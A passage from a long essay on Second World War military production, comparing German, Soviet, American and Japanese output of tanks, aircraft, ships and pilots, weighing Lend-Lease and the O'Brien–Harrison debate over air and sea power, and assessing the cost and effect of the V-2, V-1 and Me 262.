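Tooze's argument helps explain why German output grew when it did, but it is less useful for comparing Germany with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet Union made only about 8 million tonnes of steel, well under half the German figure, yet built four times as many tanks. Much of the difference must come from how each country used its steel.

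Tooze has also questioned the idea that German factories had the wrong machines. After the war, American investigators concluded that Germany had a huge stock of general-purpose tools suited to craft work, while the United States used specialised ones. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) tested this with surveys that counted each country's machine tools by type. It found that the two countries had similar machines in different proportions, and that Germany had largely caught up with the American pattern by 1945. An earlier version, *The Cutting Edge of Modernity* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2003), did find that German investment lagged in some kinds of machine important for mass production.

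Neither study covers Soviet factories, but together they suggest that German industry could have made longer runs of fewer types of weapon with much of the equipment it had. That supports Harrison's emphasis on the armed forces' choices and weakens the part of the mass-production argument that depends on special-purpose tools.

### How a shipyard learned to build tanks

Soviet planners had hoped to build tanks in new tractor factories, which seemed easy to convert. Melnikov (2021) describes how the plants at Stalingrad, Kharkov and Chelyabinsk failed to start tank production in the 1930s. The government had to turn to older locomotive and shipbuilding works, which had made heavy machinery in series before the revolution. The Chelyabinsk plant became a major tank producer during the war, but only after it took in an evacuated Leningrad factory, and it used little tractor technology. As with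 German gun turrets before 1914, general industrial capacity was a poor guide to what a country could make quickly.

Plant 112 in Gorky, now Nizhny Novgorod, was a shipyard that built submarines. In the summer of 1941 it received orders to make the T-34, the main Soviet medium tank. Each T-34 took the plant 14,559 hours of work in 1941 and 4,423 by the first half of 1945, according to Pustyrev's Russian dissertation on the city's tank industry, which uses factory archives.

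Many small simplifications produced this fall:

- From December 1941, the plant stopped machining the edges of hull plates.
- Workers cast turrets in steel moulds, where they had previously packed each mould by hand.
- Spot welding took the place of many rivets.
- A designer found that mechanics could remove the gun by jacking up the back of the turret, so the plant no longer had to build a hatch there.
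- A new way of hardening the turret once instead of twice saved four and a half hours.

Plant 112 did much of its early work without the equipment usually associated with mass production. It welded hulls mostly by hand, and got its first two automatic welding machines in June 1943 and its first special-purpose machine tools of a new type a month later. Its assembly shop had a trench for a conveyor but could not get enough parts to run one. Output still grew rapidly until the end of summer 1942, then fell. The plant did not consistently meet its targets until June 1944.

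Prices fell as well. According to Tank Archives' *T-34 Prices* (2018), a T-34 from Plant 183, the largest producer, cost 433,100 roubles in 1940 and 136,600 in 1943. Plant 112, which built fewer than half as many, charged 179,300 that year.

The haste reduced quality. Pustyrev reports that in 1942 a turret from one factory would not fit a hull from another, which enraged Stalin, and that simplified methods led to cracks in 35 per cent of the hulls Plant 112 made that year. This evidence contradicts Harrison, who associates the Soviet approach with robust weapons and interchangeable parts. Pustyrev also cites reports that half of all T-34s constantly needed repair for reasons other than battle damage, and that some crews sabotaged their tanks to avoid fighting in them.

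In June 1942 Stalin told designers to put off new tanks and improve the existing ones, starting with the gearbox and the crew's view out. The proportion of cracked hulls at Plant 112 fell to 14 per cent in 1943 and 6 per cent in 1944. Because the production run was long, engineers had time to fix faults in a tank the army already had in large numbers.

### The T-34, the Panther and the Tiger

In 1941 the T-34 had a better gun and better armour than almost any German tank, and the Soviet Union had many of them. *The T-34 in WWII*, on the website Operation Barbarossa, counts 1,225 built before the German invasion and 1,886 more by the end of the year. The website Globe at War calculates that the Red Army fielded slightly more T-34s in 1941 than Germany had armoured vehicles able to fight them, and 1.7 times as many tanks if the heavier KVs are included.

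The Red Army nevertheless lost about 20,500 tanks that year, by the official count of Russian military historian Grigory Krivosheev. Most were older models, and crews abandoned many of them when they broke down or ran out of fuel. Better tanks, and more of them, were of limited use to an army with poorly trained crews, few radios and commanders whom the Germans had taken by surprise.

Germany responded to the T-34 with the Panther, which entered combat in 1943. It already had the heavier Tiger in production.

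| | T-34 | Panther | Tiger I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 31 tonnes (1943) | 45 tonnes | 57 tonnes |
| Main gun | 76 mm, then 85 mm from 1944 | long 75 mm | 88 mm |
| Front hull armour | 45 mm, sloped | 80 mm, sloped | 100 mm |
| Price | 137,000–211,000 roubles (1943) | about 117,000 marks* | about 251,000 marks* |
| Number built | about 58,000 by the end of 1945 | about 5,800 by the end of 1944 | about 1,400 by the end of 1944 |

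*Commonly quoted prices, without gun or radio.

History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production* lists 35,595 T-34s with the smaller gun. The T-34 total adds about 22,600 of the later version to that figure.

The labour hours that popular accounts often quote for the T-34 and the Tiger are not comparable. The 300,000 hours for a Tiger come from a German crew manual and cover a complete tank with everything that went into it, while the few thousand for a T-34 cover only the work done at Plant 112, which bought engines, gearboxes and other parts from elsewhere. Costs in roubles and marks are also hard to compare, because neither government let markets set weapons prices.

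Comparing German tanks with one another is safer. The Panzer IV, Germany's older medium tank, cost about 103,000 marks on the same basis. Under the square law, the break-even rule for a fixed budget required a Panther to be about 1.3 times as effective as a Panzer IV, and a Tiger nearly six times as effective. Under the linear law, the Tiger's figure falls to about 2.4. On price alone, the Panther looks like a sensible purchase and the Tiger a doubtful one.

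Both suffered from poor reliability. Of the new Panthers sent to Kursk, 184 were ready for action when the battle began on 5 July 1943, but only about 40 were ready two days later. Mines and gunfire disabled some, and mechanical failures disabled many others. German crews, much like Red Army crews in 1941, therefore often could not make use of their tanks' quality.

There was still a case for better tanks. A larger number of cheaper ones would have needed more crews and fuel, and Germany was short of both. Extra Panzer IVs might have stood idle for lack of petrol. Harrison's 1998 survey makes a similar point about the country as a whole, which was too small to compete with its enemies in quantity but developed enough to compete in quality.

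### Tank losses and the square law

From 1940 to 1945 the Soviet Union built 2.4 times as many tanks and self-propelled guns as Germany. To make up for this in a long war of attrition, each German vehicle would have needed to be 2.4 times as effective under the linear law, or nearly six times as effective under the square law.

German forces destroyed far more armoured vehicles than they lost. WW2 Weapons' *Russian vs German tanks in WW II* puts T-34 losses at about 44,000, or 82 per cent of production. That is almost as many as all the tanks and self-propelled guns in Harrison's German totals. Krivosheev counts 96,500 Soviet losses of all types. German losses in the east are harder to establish, but a common estimate is one vehicle for every three Soviet ones.

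German forces in the east destroyed three Soviet vehicles for each one they lost, which was about the rate they needed to hold their own, or a little below it, and they could not keep that up for four years. The Soviet Union built 2.4 times as many vehicles as Germany, but the Red Army also began the war with more than 20,000 tanks and received 11,900 from its allies. With wartime production, that made about 133,000 vehicles, nearly three for every one that Germany built from 1940 on. Germany also had to send part of its production to Africa, Italy and France.

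The same losses imply very different levels of quality under the two laws. If German forces faced three times their number and lost one vehicle for every three they destroyed, each German vehicle was nine times as effective as a Soviet one under the square law and three times as effective under the linear law. It is hard to believe that the vehicles themselves were nine times as effective, especially as most German tanks were not Panthers or Tigers. Even a threefold advantage must reflect much besides tank design, since anti-tank guns, mines and aircraft destroyed many Soviet tanks, and more than a fifth of all the losses came in the chaos of 1941. Lucas and Turkes found that neither law fitted Kursk well, so these figures are best treated as rough bounds.

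The comparison does support the argument about replacements. The Soviet Union could lose most of the T-34s it built and still end the war with a larger tank force than Germany, because its factories were near full output by the end of 1942.

### Food, lives and foreign supplies

Poor countries usually fared badly in the world wars. Broadberry and Harrison (2008), in *Economics of the World Wars*, explain that once factories turned to weapons, they had little left to sell to peasants, who then kept their food. Cities went hungry and the economy broke down, as it did in Russia in 1917. The Soviet Union avoided this mainly because Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms, a policy that caused a terrible famine in the early 1930s but let the state take the harvest whether or not it had anything to offer in return.

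Control over food let the Soviet government move resources to the war quickly. Between 1940 and 1942, the military share of national income rose by 44 percentage points to about three-fifths. No other great power matched this rise in two years, and Germany's largest was 29 points. The Soviet command economy later fell behind the United States in new technology, but in 1942 its task was to make more of a few known designs.

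With the economy a third smaller, this left very little for civilians. The figures imply that non-military output fell by more than two-thirds in two years. The population under Soviet control also shrank, so non-military output per person fell less, perhaps by about half.

About 25 million Soviet citizens died in the war, compared with 6.5 million Germans. Much of the Soviet toll came from German forces murdering civilians, starving prisoners of war and besieging Leningrad, which had nothing to do with a preference for mass. But the official Russian count of military deaths alone is about 8.7 million, compared with roughly 5 million for Germany on all fronts. Sending hurriedly trained crews into battle in unreliable tanks added to the Soviet losses, although nobody has established by how much.

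The United States and Britain sent the Soviet Union supplies without charge under the Lend-Lease programme. These included 11,900 tanks and self-propelled guns, equal to about 12 per cent of Soviet wartime production, but other goods probably mattered more. The Soviet Union received about 400,000 trucks and jeeps, more than its own factories built during the war, as well as nearly 2,000 locomotives, aviation fuel, metals and processed food. These goods let Soviet industry concentrate on weapons and gave the Red Army the transport to advance quickly after 1943.

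Lend-Lease cannot explain the surge of 1942, because only about a sixth of the American supplies, by weight, had left port by the end of that year. It did much to sustain output afterwards, when the Soviet economy was close to exhaustion. Broadberry and Harrison conclude that the aid helped to prevent a Soviet defeat and shortened the war. They add that it kept the Red Army fighting and so mainly saved American and British lives, a fact that Soviet people deeply resented.

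## Allied production of aircraft and ships, 1941 to 1945

The trucks, food and fuel that reached the Red Army under Lend-Lease came mostly from the United States, which had barely begun to make weapons when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Three years later it was making more of them than Germany, Japan and Britain combined. Together with British and Soviet output, this gave the Allies a large lead over the Axis powers (Germany, Japan and Italy) in almost every kind of weapon. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, gives these totals for the whole war:

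| | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of military service (millions) | 106.4 | 76.9 | 1.4 |
| Combat aircraft (thousands) | 370 | 144 | 2.6 |
| Machine guns (thousands) | 4,827 | 1,646 | 2.9 |
| Guns (thousands) | 1,357 | 462 | 2.9 |
| Armoured vehicles (thousands) | 216 | 51 | 4.2 |
| Mortars (thousands) | 516 | 100 | 5.2 |
| Major naval vessels | 8,999 | 1,734 | 5.2 |

The naval figures are the least comparable, because the German ones cover only submarines. Soviet factories made nearly half of the Allied armoured vehicles but less than a third of the aircraft. In a long war, Axis aircraft would have needed to be 2.6 times as effective as Allied ones under the linear law, and 6.6 times under the square law.

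Harrison adds that German and Japanese leaders had gambled on campaigns too short for production totals to matter, and until late 1941 this mostly worked.

### How American output grew

Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, reproduces Harrison's estimates of what the main powers spent on combat munitions, in billions of dollars at American prices of 1944:

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
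| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 |
| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Soviet Union | 5.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Germany | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| Japan | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

Britain made more munitions than the United States as late as 1941. In Broadberry and Harrison's collection *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), the historian David Edgerton notes that Britain built more aircraft than any other country in 1940, because it had planned specialised arms factories long before the war.

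American output then rose more than eightfold in two years. Gropman argues that high output was to be expected, not a miracle, because the United States had plenty of raw materials, a large skilled workforce and an ocean on either side to keep bombers away. He thinks it could have produced more. Five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941. The government set up its first board to study mobilisation in August 1939, but didn't create an office with enough power to settle disputes between the agencies that followed until May 1943.

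Those idle workers also let the country make weapons without taking as much from civilians as the Soviet Union did. Gropman reports that consumer spending rose during the war, but the economist Price Fishback, in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, finds that consumption did not grow.

Much of the preparation came before Pearl Harbor. Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II* describes "educational orders", small contracts the US government placed from 1938 to teach firms how to make complicated weapons. British and French orders, and later Lend-Lease, gave companies a reason to expand. But firms feared being left with useless factories after the war, so the government paid for most of the new ones. In 1942 it supplied about $3.5 billion of the $3.8 billion the country spent on industrial construction.

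Officials had expected car makers to adapt their assembly lines to tanks fairly easily. The car makers did not have to at first, because the army had a separate tank plant built outside Detroit from the summer of 1940, and car production continued. The government stopped civilian car production only in February 1942, which freed workers, machine tools and hundreds of suppliers. General Motors converted five plants in the eastern states to naval aircraft and eventually built more Avenger torpedo bombers than Grumman, which had designed them. One maker of car springs organised brick companies, stove manufacturers and hardware firms to cut, harden and machine armour plate, which was expensive but arrived on time.

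Conversion could still be slow. Ford began work on an enormous bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. By the end of 1942 the plant had delivered only a few dozen aircraft, and it did not reach a rate of about one an hour until 1944.

Shipyards sped up sooner. A pre-war programme to build 50 merchant ships a year had already produced standard designs, and the government doubled the target in 1940 and then doubled it again. For the Liberty ship, the main wartime cargo vessel, designers chose an old-fashioned engine because factories could make it in large numbers. Yards welded hulls instead of riveting them. Subcontractors made whole sections elsewhere, and cranes lifted them into place. According to Bokel and Clark, the time to build a merchant ship fell from 240 days in January 1942 to 53 days a year later, and the labour required fell by about half. A destroyer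 took 23 months to build in 1940 and six and a half in 1942. The country added 99 shipyards to the 32 that could build large vessels when the war began.

Aircraft factories benefited from the same kind of learning. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright had found that average labour per aircraft fell by about a fifth each time the total number a factory had built doubled. If the first aircraft takes H hours, the average over the first n is then

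H × n^(−0.32)

On average, each of the first 1,000 aircraft took about a ninth as many hours to build as the first one. Long runs of one design therefore cut costs, as they did for the T-34.

The new factories needed more aluminium and a new source of rubber. American plants could make 300 million pounds of aluminium a year before the war and 2.3 billion by the end of the expansion. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off nearly all of the United States' natural rubber, leaving it with a stockpile equal to about a year's civilian use. The United States built a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing and produced 234,000 tons in 1943 and more than 800,000 in the last year of the war.

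### Carriers, aircraft and pilots in the Pacific

The war against Japan shows most clearly how these factories changed the balance of forces, because Japan began with the stronger air force. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), written by civilians for the American government, counts 2,625 Japanese aircraft in front-line units on 7 December 1941. The Allies had about 1,300 land-based aircraft in the region, most of them obsolete, and the Japanese destroyed half of these on the ground. Japan's pilots typically had 500 to 800 flying hours, and about half of its army pilots had fought in China or against the Soviet Union.

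| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large and light carriers, end of year** | | | | |
| Japan | 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| United States | 7 | 4 | 19 | 25 |
| **Military aircraft built (thousands)** | | | | |
| Japan | 5 | 9 | 17 | 28 |
| United States | 19 | 48 | 86 | 96 |
| **Naval pilots** | | | | |
| Japan | 3,615 | 4,461 | 9,671 | 10,876 |
| United States | 4,617 | 11,160 | 26,651 | 48,299 |

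The American pilot figures are for July of each year and include the marines and coast guard. They come from *Aviation Personnel on Active Duty*, an appendix to *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*. The Japanese figures come from Japan's official war history, as translated in Nippon Rikukaigun's *IJN pilots and planes*. They are for the following January, except in the last column, where they are for April 1945. The table therefore understates the American lead in pilots.

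Only three of the seven American carriers were in the Pacific when the war began. In May 1942, at the Battle of the Coral Sea, each side lost one carrier. At Midway in June, three American carriers faced four Japanese ones, and the Americans sank all four and lost one. Further losses in the Solomon Islands left both navies short of carriers. The American total of four at the end of 1942 includes the Essex, which joined the fleet only on 31 December.

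The Essex was the first of 17 large carriers that the United States completed during the war. The United States also turned nine unfinished cruisers into light carriers, and *Ships of the U.S. Navy, 1940-1945* shows all nine entering service between January and December 1943. The navy used standard merchant hulls for smaller escort carriers, as a 1944 navy booklet in GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy* explains. Bokel and Clark count 110 escort carriers, which protected convoys and delivered aircraft.

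Japan drew up its own plan for new carriers on 30 June 1942. John W. Whitman, a writer on military history, calls the plan's goals impossible for an industrial base that was building very few warships. Japan completed five large carriers in 1944 but lost three of them before the end of the year.

American aircraft output was about five times Japan's in 1942, yet the United States did not have more aircraft in the field than Japan until late 1943, according to the Survey. Most of the new aircraft went to Europe, to training schools or to allies. The rest needed crews, mechanics, airfields and ships before they could be used in combat thousands of miles from home. A year's production was a better guide to strength at the front a year or more later than to strength at the time.

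### How Japan lost its advantage in pilots

Before the war, the Japanese navy trained a small number of excellent airmen and kept few in reserve. The naval historian Mark Peattie argued in a Hoover Institution essay that this made sense only for a short war. The navy had also ordered aircraft with little armour or fuel-tank protection, so it was more likely to lose crews it could not easily replace.

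The United States began to expand pilot training at once. On 16 December 1941, the Secretary of the Navy approved an increase from 800 students a month to 2,500, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. By mid-1943 the navy was training 20,000 pilots a year. The army was training about 500 pilots a year in 1938, according to a wartime report in Time magazine, and trained 65,797 in 1943, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

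Japanese figures suggest that Japan lost its best naval airmen gradually, though popular accounts often attribute the loss to Midway. The navy lost 188 aircrew in June 1942, the month of Midway, and 1,362 between August and November, during the fighting over Guadalcanal in the Solomons. Japanese destroyers rescued two-thirds of the pilots from the carriers sunk at Midway.

The same tables sort pilots by years since training, so the pilots of 1941 can be followed over time. About 1,760 had at least two years' experience at the end of that year, and about 1,270 of them were still listed as pilots two years later. Of the 1,810 newer pilots, about 920 remained. By the end of 1943 the navy had lost about two-fifths of its 1941 pilots, including any who had stopped flying for other reasons. The Survey's statement that Japan had largely used up its experienced pilots by then seems too strong, although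 some of the survivors were probably instructors or unfit to fight.

The proportion of Japanese navy pilots with less than two years' experience rose from half to more than three-quarters as the navy took in large numbers of beginners. It could not train them properly, partly because American submarines and aircraft were sinking the tankers that brought its fuel. By the surrender, the average Japanese pilot had just over 100 flying hours and the average American had 600. By losing the contest in ships and fuel, Japan had also lost its advantage in pilot skill.

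### American quality rose with quantity

In 1941 Japan's main naval fighter, the Mitsubishi Zero, could outmanoeuvre any American fighter it met. Its engine produced only about 1,000 horsepower, so its designers saved weight by leaving out armour. The American Hellcat, which reached the Pacific in 1943, had an engine of about 2,000 horsepower, so it could carry more protection and still fly faster.

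Peattie traces the difference to the size of the American aircraft industry and to the laboratories that supported it. Several teams could develop new engines and aircraft while factories built the current ones. Japan also designed better fighters than the Zero, but it had far fewer engineers and took twice as long to develop a new aircraft. The Zero remained its navy's main fighter until the end of the war.

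Radar gave American ships early warning of attacks. Officers in a new kind of control room plotted the positions of approaching aircraft and sent fighters to intercept them. From 1943, American anti-aircraft shells also had proximity fuses. Each fuse contained a tiny radio set that detonated the shell near an aircraft, so gunners no longer had to score a direct hit. The fuse depended on mass production as much as on invention, because a ship fired many shells for each aircraft it brought down.

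The Survey estimates that Japan lost about 50,000 aircraft, fewer than 20,000 of them in combat. The United States lost 8,700 on combat missions in the Pacific, more than 60 per cent of them to anti-aircraft fire, so Japanese fighters shot down fewer than 3,500 American aircraft. In 1942, when American units were still outnumbered, they already inflicted more losses than they suffered, so their success in the air did not begin with superior numbers.

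By June 1944 Japan's disadvantage was overwhelming. When its carriers tried to defend the Mariana Islands, the navy lost three carriers and 1,532 airmen in about two weeks. Its commanders then turned to kamikaze attacks, in which a pilot with little skill flew his aircraft into a ship. Of 2,550 kamikaze missions up to the end of the Okinawa campaign, 475 hit a ship or exploded close enough to damage one. They sank about 45 vessels, mostly destroyers, and none larger than an escort carrier.

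### O'Brien's case for the air and sea war

The historian Phillips O'Brien argues that aircraft and ships decided the war, including the war on land. Most accounts give the Red Army the main credit for defeating Germany, because it fought the largest battles and killed the most German soldiers. O'Brien looks instead at what countries built and how their enemies destroyed it.

Reviewing O'Brien's book *How the War Was Won*, Harrison (2015), in *World War II*, compares the shares of arms output that five countries devoted to air and naval weapons in 1943 or 1944:

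| Country | Share |
|---|---|
| Japan | 83% |
| United States | 74% |
| Germany | 65% |
| Britain | 65% |
| Soviet Union | 33% |

The British figure measures workers instead of money, and O'Brien elsewhere puts it at 70 per cent or more. In July 1944, when German arms output peaked, aircraft made up 48 per cent of it, and tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles made up about 8 per cent.

In his chapter for Broadberry and Harrison, O'Brien explains that the Allies prevented much of the Axis powers' equipment from reaching battle. Some was never built, because factories lacked materials or transport. He estimates that bombing kept German aircraft production in the second half of 1943 about 10 per cent below what Germany had expected. Bombing also damaged factories, though less than air commanders had hoped. Many finished aircraft crashed on the way to the front because they had hidden faults,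 poor maintenance or badly trained pilots. In terms of the replacement equations, the Allies were reducing the enemy's monthly deliveries as well as destroying units in combat.

The air war also drew weapons away from Germany's armies. By the last year of the war, anti-aircraft guns accounted for more than 10 per cent of German arms output. From the summer of 1943, Germany kept most of its fighters at home to oppose the bombers, which left its troops on every front with little air cover.

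By comparison, land battles destroyed little equipment. O'Brien puts German armour losses at Kursk at about 0.2 per cent of annual output. He must mean the output of all weapons, because 0.2 per cent of the tanks and self-propelled guns Germany built in 1943 would be only about 21 vehicles. If armour made up 7 per cent of arms output, the loss was closer to 300 vehicles, which is still only 3 per cent of a year's armour production.

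O'Brien also thinks historians have underrated Japan. In 1942 and 1943 it made about as much steel as the Soviet Union and mined more coal. The Soviet Union turned its steel into tanks, while Japan needed a similar amount for warships and merchant ships.

His account of weapons lost outside combat is strong on German fighters and Japanese fuel, but some of its evidence can be read in other ways. More than 60 per cent of Japan's aircraft losses happened outside combat. But by the Survey's figures, about two-thirds of American aircraft losses in the Pacific also happened outside combat, excluding training accidents at home. Flying long distances in wartime was dangerous for everyone, so Allied pressure cannot explain all of Japan's losses outside combat.

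Estimating how many weapons a country could have built without Allied attacks is harder still. Wartime plans are a poor guide, as Japan's carrier plan showed. WW2 Weapons' *Military production of Japan* lists imports of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at 909,000 tonnes in 1943, 376,000 in 1944 and 15,000 in 1945. Yet Japanese aircraft output rose by about two-thirds in 1944 and peaked that September. The blockade eventually crippled Japan, but it took a long time.

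Economies can also work around shortages. In another chapter of the same collection, Harrison reports the economist Mançur Olson's conclusion that no particular good is essential, because people can usually meet the same need in another way. The United States did this when it lost its supply of natural rubber. Substitution helps explain why years of bombing and blockade did not make Germany or Japan collapse sooner.

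### Harrison's reply

Harrison had long argued that the Eastern Front mattered most, but O'Brien's book persuaded him that this view was overstated. He agrees with O'Brien that the Soviet Union contributed little to the air and sea war. It lost half its wartime combat aircraft in accidents, and most of the rest never flew more than a few kilometres into German-held territory.

But he thinks O'Brien in turn gives too little weight to people and territory. Germany could replace the 2,000 tanks and 10,000 guns it lost at Stalingrad with a fraction of a year's production, but it could not replace the 800,000 men so easily. Aircraft need airfields, factories need land, and the Allies could not finally disarm Germany until their infantry occupied it. If the Soviet Union had been defeated, the war at sea and in the air would have been much harder and longer, and the United States would have obtained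 the atomic bomb in very different circumstances.

Harrison's alternative is that the war "was decided everywhere at once". Ships, aircraft and infantry could partly substitute for one another, so a sensible government would move resources between them until the last million dollars spent on each added the same fighting power. The best division differed by country. The Soviet Union, with a huge land front, built an army, while Japan, with an empire of islands, built a navy and an air force. If every country had got its division right, no single weapon or theatre would have been decisive.

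This does not quite follow. Even if the last million dollars spent in each theatre brought equal returns, one theatre could have contributed far more in total than another. Governments are also unlikely to have come close to the best division of resources, since rival services fought over them in most countries. Japan's heavy investment in battleships is one likely mistake. Harrison's practical objection is stronger than the theoretical one. Spending on the air and sea war reflects what governments thought important, but the outcome also depended on Soviet soldiers, whose cost in rubles was low.

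O'Brien and Harrison both think that the Allies won by producing and using more equipment. They disagree about where it did the most damage, but that dispute has only limited bearing on the question of mass versus quality.

### Did strategy matter more than output?

A more direct challenge is the view that commanders won the Pacific war before the factories could. Big Serge, who writes a military history newsletter under that pseudonym, accepts that Japan rarely managed more than a quarter of American output, but argues that the United States broke much of Japan's strength at the Coral Sea, Midway and the Solomons, when the balance of forces was roughly even or favoured Japan.

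The figures for carriers and aircraft support this account of 1942. American codebreakers learned in advance where the Japanese would attack, which let the navy concentrate its few carriers there. Japan also made the mistake of trying to extend its defensive line towards Australia and Midway after its easy early victories, instead of fortifying what it had taken. It then made another by sending troops and aircraft to Guadalcanal in batches too small to win.

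The American victory at Midway probably did more to shorten the war than to decide who would win it. If the United States had lost all three of its carriers there and Japan none, with every other loss unchanged, the United States would have had 18 large and light carriers at the end of 1943 and Japan 13, compared with the actual 19 and 9. American shipyards would have restored the lead within about 18 months, although Japan could have done a good deal of damage in the meantime.

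Harrison argues that a side with more resources can survive bad strategy, while a single bad decision can ruin a side with fewer. He also argues that supplies tended to decide the result more than morale did, because armies seldom fell apart in either world war and defeat often made commanders more imaginative and determined. He adds that British and American troops often lost when they met the Germans or Japanese on equal terms.

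The fighting in north-west Europe supports his argument. *Logistics, the Allies’ wonder weapon*, an Engelsberg Ideas piece by the economics writer Duncan Weldon, cites an American study which found that German soldiers inflicted casualties at about a 50 per cent higher rate than they suffered. The Allies made up for this with artillery and aircraft, and in 1944 and 1945 they fired about ten shells for each German one. During Operation Goodwood, a British attack in Normandy in July 1944, the Germans damaged or destroyed 493 British tanks. The British repaired 218 of them within a day and could replace the 156 they lost for good, while the Germans could not replace the 83 tanks and assault guns they lost.

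British and American leaders chose these methods as a strategy because they could spare equipment more easily than men. Harrison's claim is hardest to test when output shaped strategy in this way, because the two cannot be separated.

Japan's leaders knew that they could not outbuild the United States or invade it. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, they planned to seize an empire in a few months, fortify its edges and inflict enough losses that a democracy would choose to negotiate. American production could defeat that plan only if Americans were willing to keep fighting for the two years it took to build a superior fleet.

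## The V-2 rocket and the atomic bomb

Germany, like Japan, looked for a way out of a production contest it could not win. It spent about two billion marks on the V-2, a long-range rocket that no air defence could stop. The United States, which was already winning that contest, spent about two billion dollars on the atomic bomb. No enemy had anything comparable when either weapon first appeared. The V-2 barely affected the war, while two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within three days.

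### What the V-2 cost and what it did

In 1936 the German army told its rocket engineers to build a missile that could carry a one-tonne warhead 270 kilometres. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942, and crews began firing it at Paris and London in September 1944. It came down faster than sound, so people on the ground had no warning and gunners could not hit it.

The estimate of two billion marks comes from historian Michael Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*. Germany built at most 6,000 missiles, according to Harrison, and fired about 3,200. Each missile fired therefore cost about 625,000 marks, as much as five Panther tanks at the price given earlier. Most of this went on development and factories, since a single V-2 cost only 100,000 marks in January 1944 and half that by March 1945. A longer production run would have lowered the fixed cost per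 missile. But even a cheap V-2 could carry its one tonne only once, while a bomber that survived could carry several tonnes again the next night.

The 3,200 missiles carried about 3,200 tonnes of warheads in total. According to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Von Braun, the V-2, and Slave Labor* (2020), some 600 British bombers dropped about 1,360 tonnes of bombs in a single night in August 1943 on Peenemünde, where the German army was developing the rocket. The whole V-2 campaign therefore delivered about the same weight as two or three such raids. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counts almost 2.7 million tons of Allied bombs in the European air war, roughly 750 times the weight of the V-2 warheads.

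The missile was also inaccurate. Crews could aim it only at a large urban area, and many missiles failed in flight or came down in open country. V-2s killed about 5,000 Allied civilians and soldiers, mostly in London and Antwerp. Neufeld points out in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019) that Allied bombers eventually could kill several times that number in one night.

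More people died making the V-2 than in attacks with it. After the raid on Peenemünde, Hitler ordered production underground, and the SS sent concentration camp prisoners to extend the tunnels of an old mine near Nordhausen. The prisoners slept in the tunnels while blasting went on around them. By the end of the first winter 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they also died. Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 deaths in the Nordhausen camps to the rocket. In total, 20,000 to 25,000 people died in the camps, but he attributes most of the other deaths to a separate programme that dug tunnels for fighter factories. Nobody has properly counted the deaths at the rocket programme's other sites, which he thinks could add up to 10,000 more.

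### A cheaper missile and other uses for the money

The German air force's V-1 was a simpler weapon, a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead similar in size to the V-2's. Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, estimates that a V-2 cost at least ten times as much to make as a V-1. By that estimate, the V-2s Germany fired cost at least 40 per cent more in total than the roughly 22,000 V-1s it launched. Yet V-2s killed about 2,750 people in Britain, compared with about 6,200 killed by V-1s.

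The V-1 also tied up more Allied forces than the V-2 did, because they could stop it. Britain moved its anti-aircraft guns to the coast and sent fast fighters to chase the missiles. Guns, fighters and barrage balloons destroyed more than 4,000 of them. The Allies could counter the V-2 only by bombing factories and looking for mobile launchers, so they devoted fewer resources to it. Bombers dropped more than 100,000 tons on V-weapon sites of all kinds, which they might otherwise have dropped on German industry or transport. That diversion helped Germany, but the cheaper V-1 was responsible for most of it.

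According to Weapons and Warfare, the Bombing Survey estimated that V-weapons production in 1944 and 1945 used resources equivalent to 24,000 fighters. That is two-thirds of a year's aircraft output. The estimate gives an idea of the programme's demands but overstates the fighting power Germany lost, because the air force lacked the fuel and trained pilots to use so many extra fighters. Radar may be a better example of what the rocket displaced. In early 1943 Walter Dornberger, the programme's military head, asked for more electronics capacity while acknowledging that this would harm radar production.

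The main delays to the V-2 were technical. Neufeld finds that disputes over priority set it back by perhaps a few months, though German generals later claimed that Hitler's doubts had held it back until it was too late. Without the bombing, the first factory would have been nearly ready in the winter of 1943–44. But test missiles were still breaking up that winter as they fell back through the atmosphere, so finishing the factory sooner would have produced a stock of defective rockets.

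The army's reasons for starting were also weak. Many of its leaders had been artillery officers in the First World War, and they saw the missile as a longer-range gun and expected it to break civilian morale. They also believed, on almost no evidence, that they were in a missile race with the United States. American and British scientists similarly feared a German atomic bomb, but they had better reason to, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938.

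### The Me 262 jet and the Type XXI submarine

The V-2 was a poor weapon no matter how many Germany built, but the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to see combat, was a much better one. It could reach 540 miles an hour, about 100 more than the best American escort fighters. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Me 262* credits it with destroying 542 Allied aircraft for the loss of 100 jets. That figure probably comes from pilots' claims, which tended to be well above actual losses in every air force. Even if accurate, it is small compared with the more than 40,000 American and British aircraft that the Bombing Survey lists as lost or damaged beyond repair in the European war.

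Germany built more than 1,400 Me 262s, but fewer than 300 saw combat. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Messerschmitt Me 262A Schwalbe* attributes this to the destruction of railways and roads, which kept most of the jets from reaching combat units. Many that arrived had no fuel, spare parts or trained pilots. Bombers destroyed hundreds more on the ground. Allied fighters waited near the airfields because the jets were slow and vulnerable when landing.

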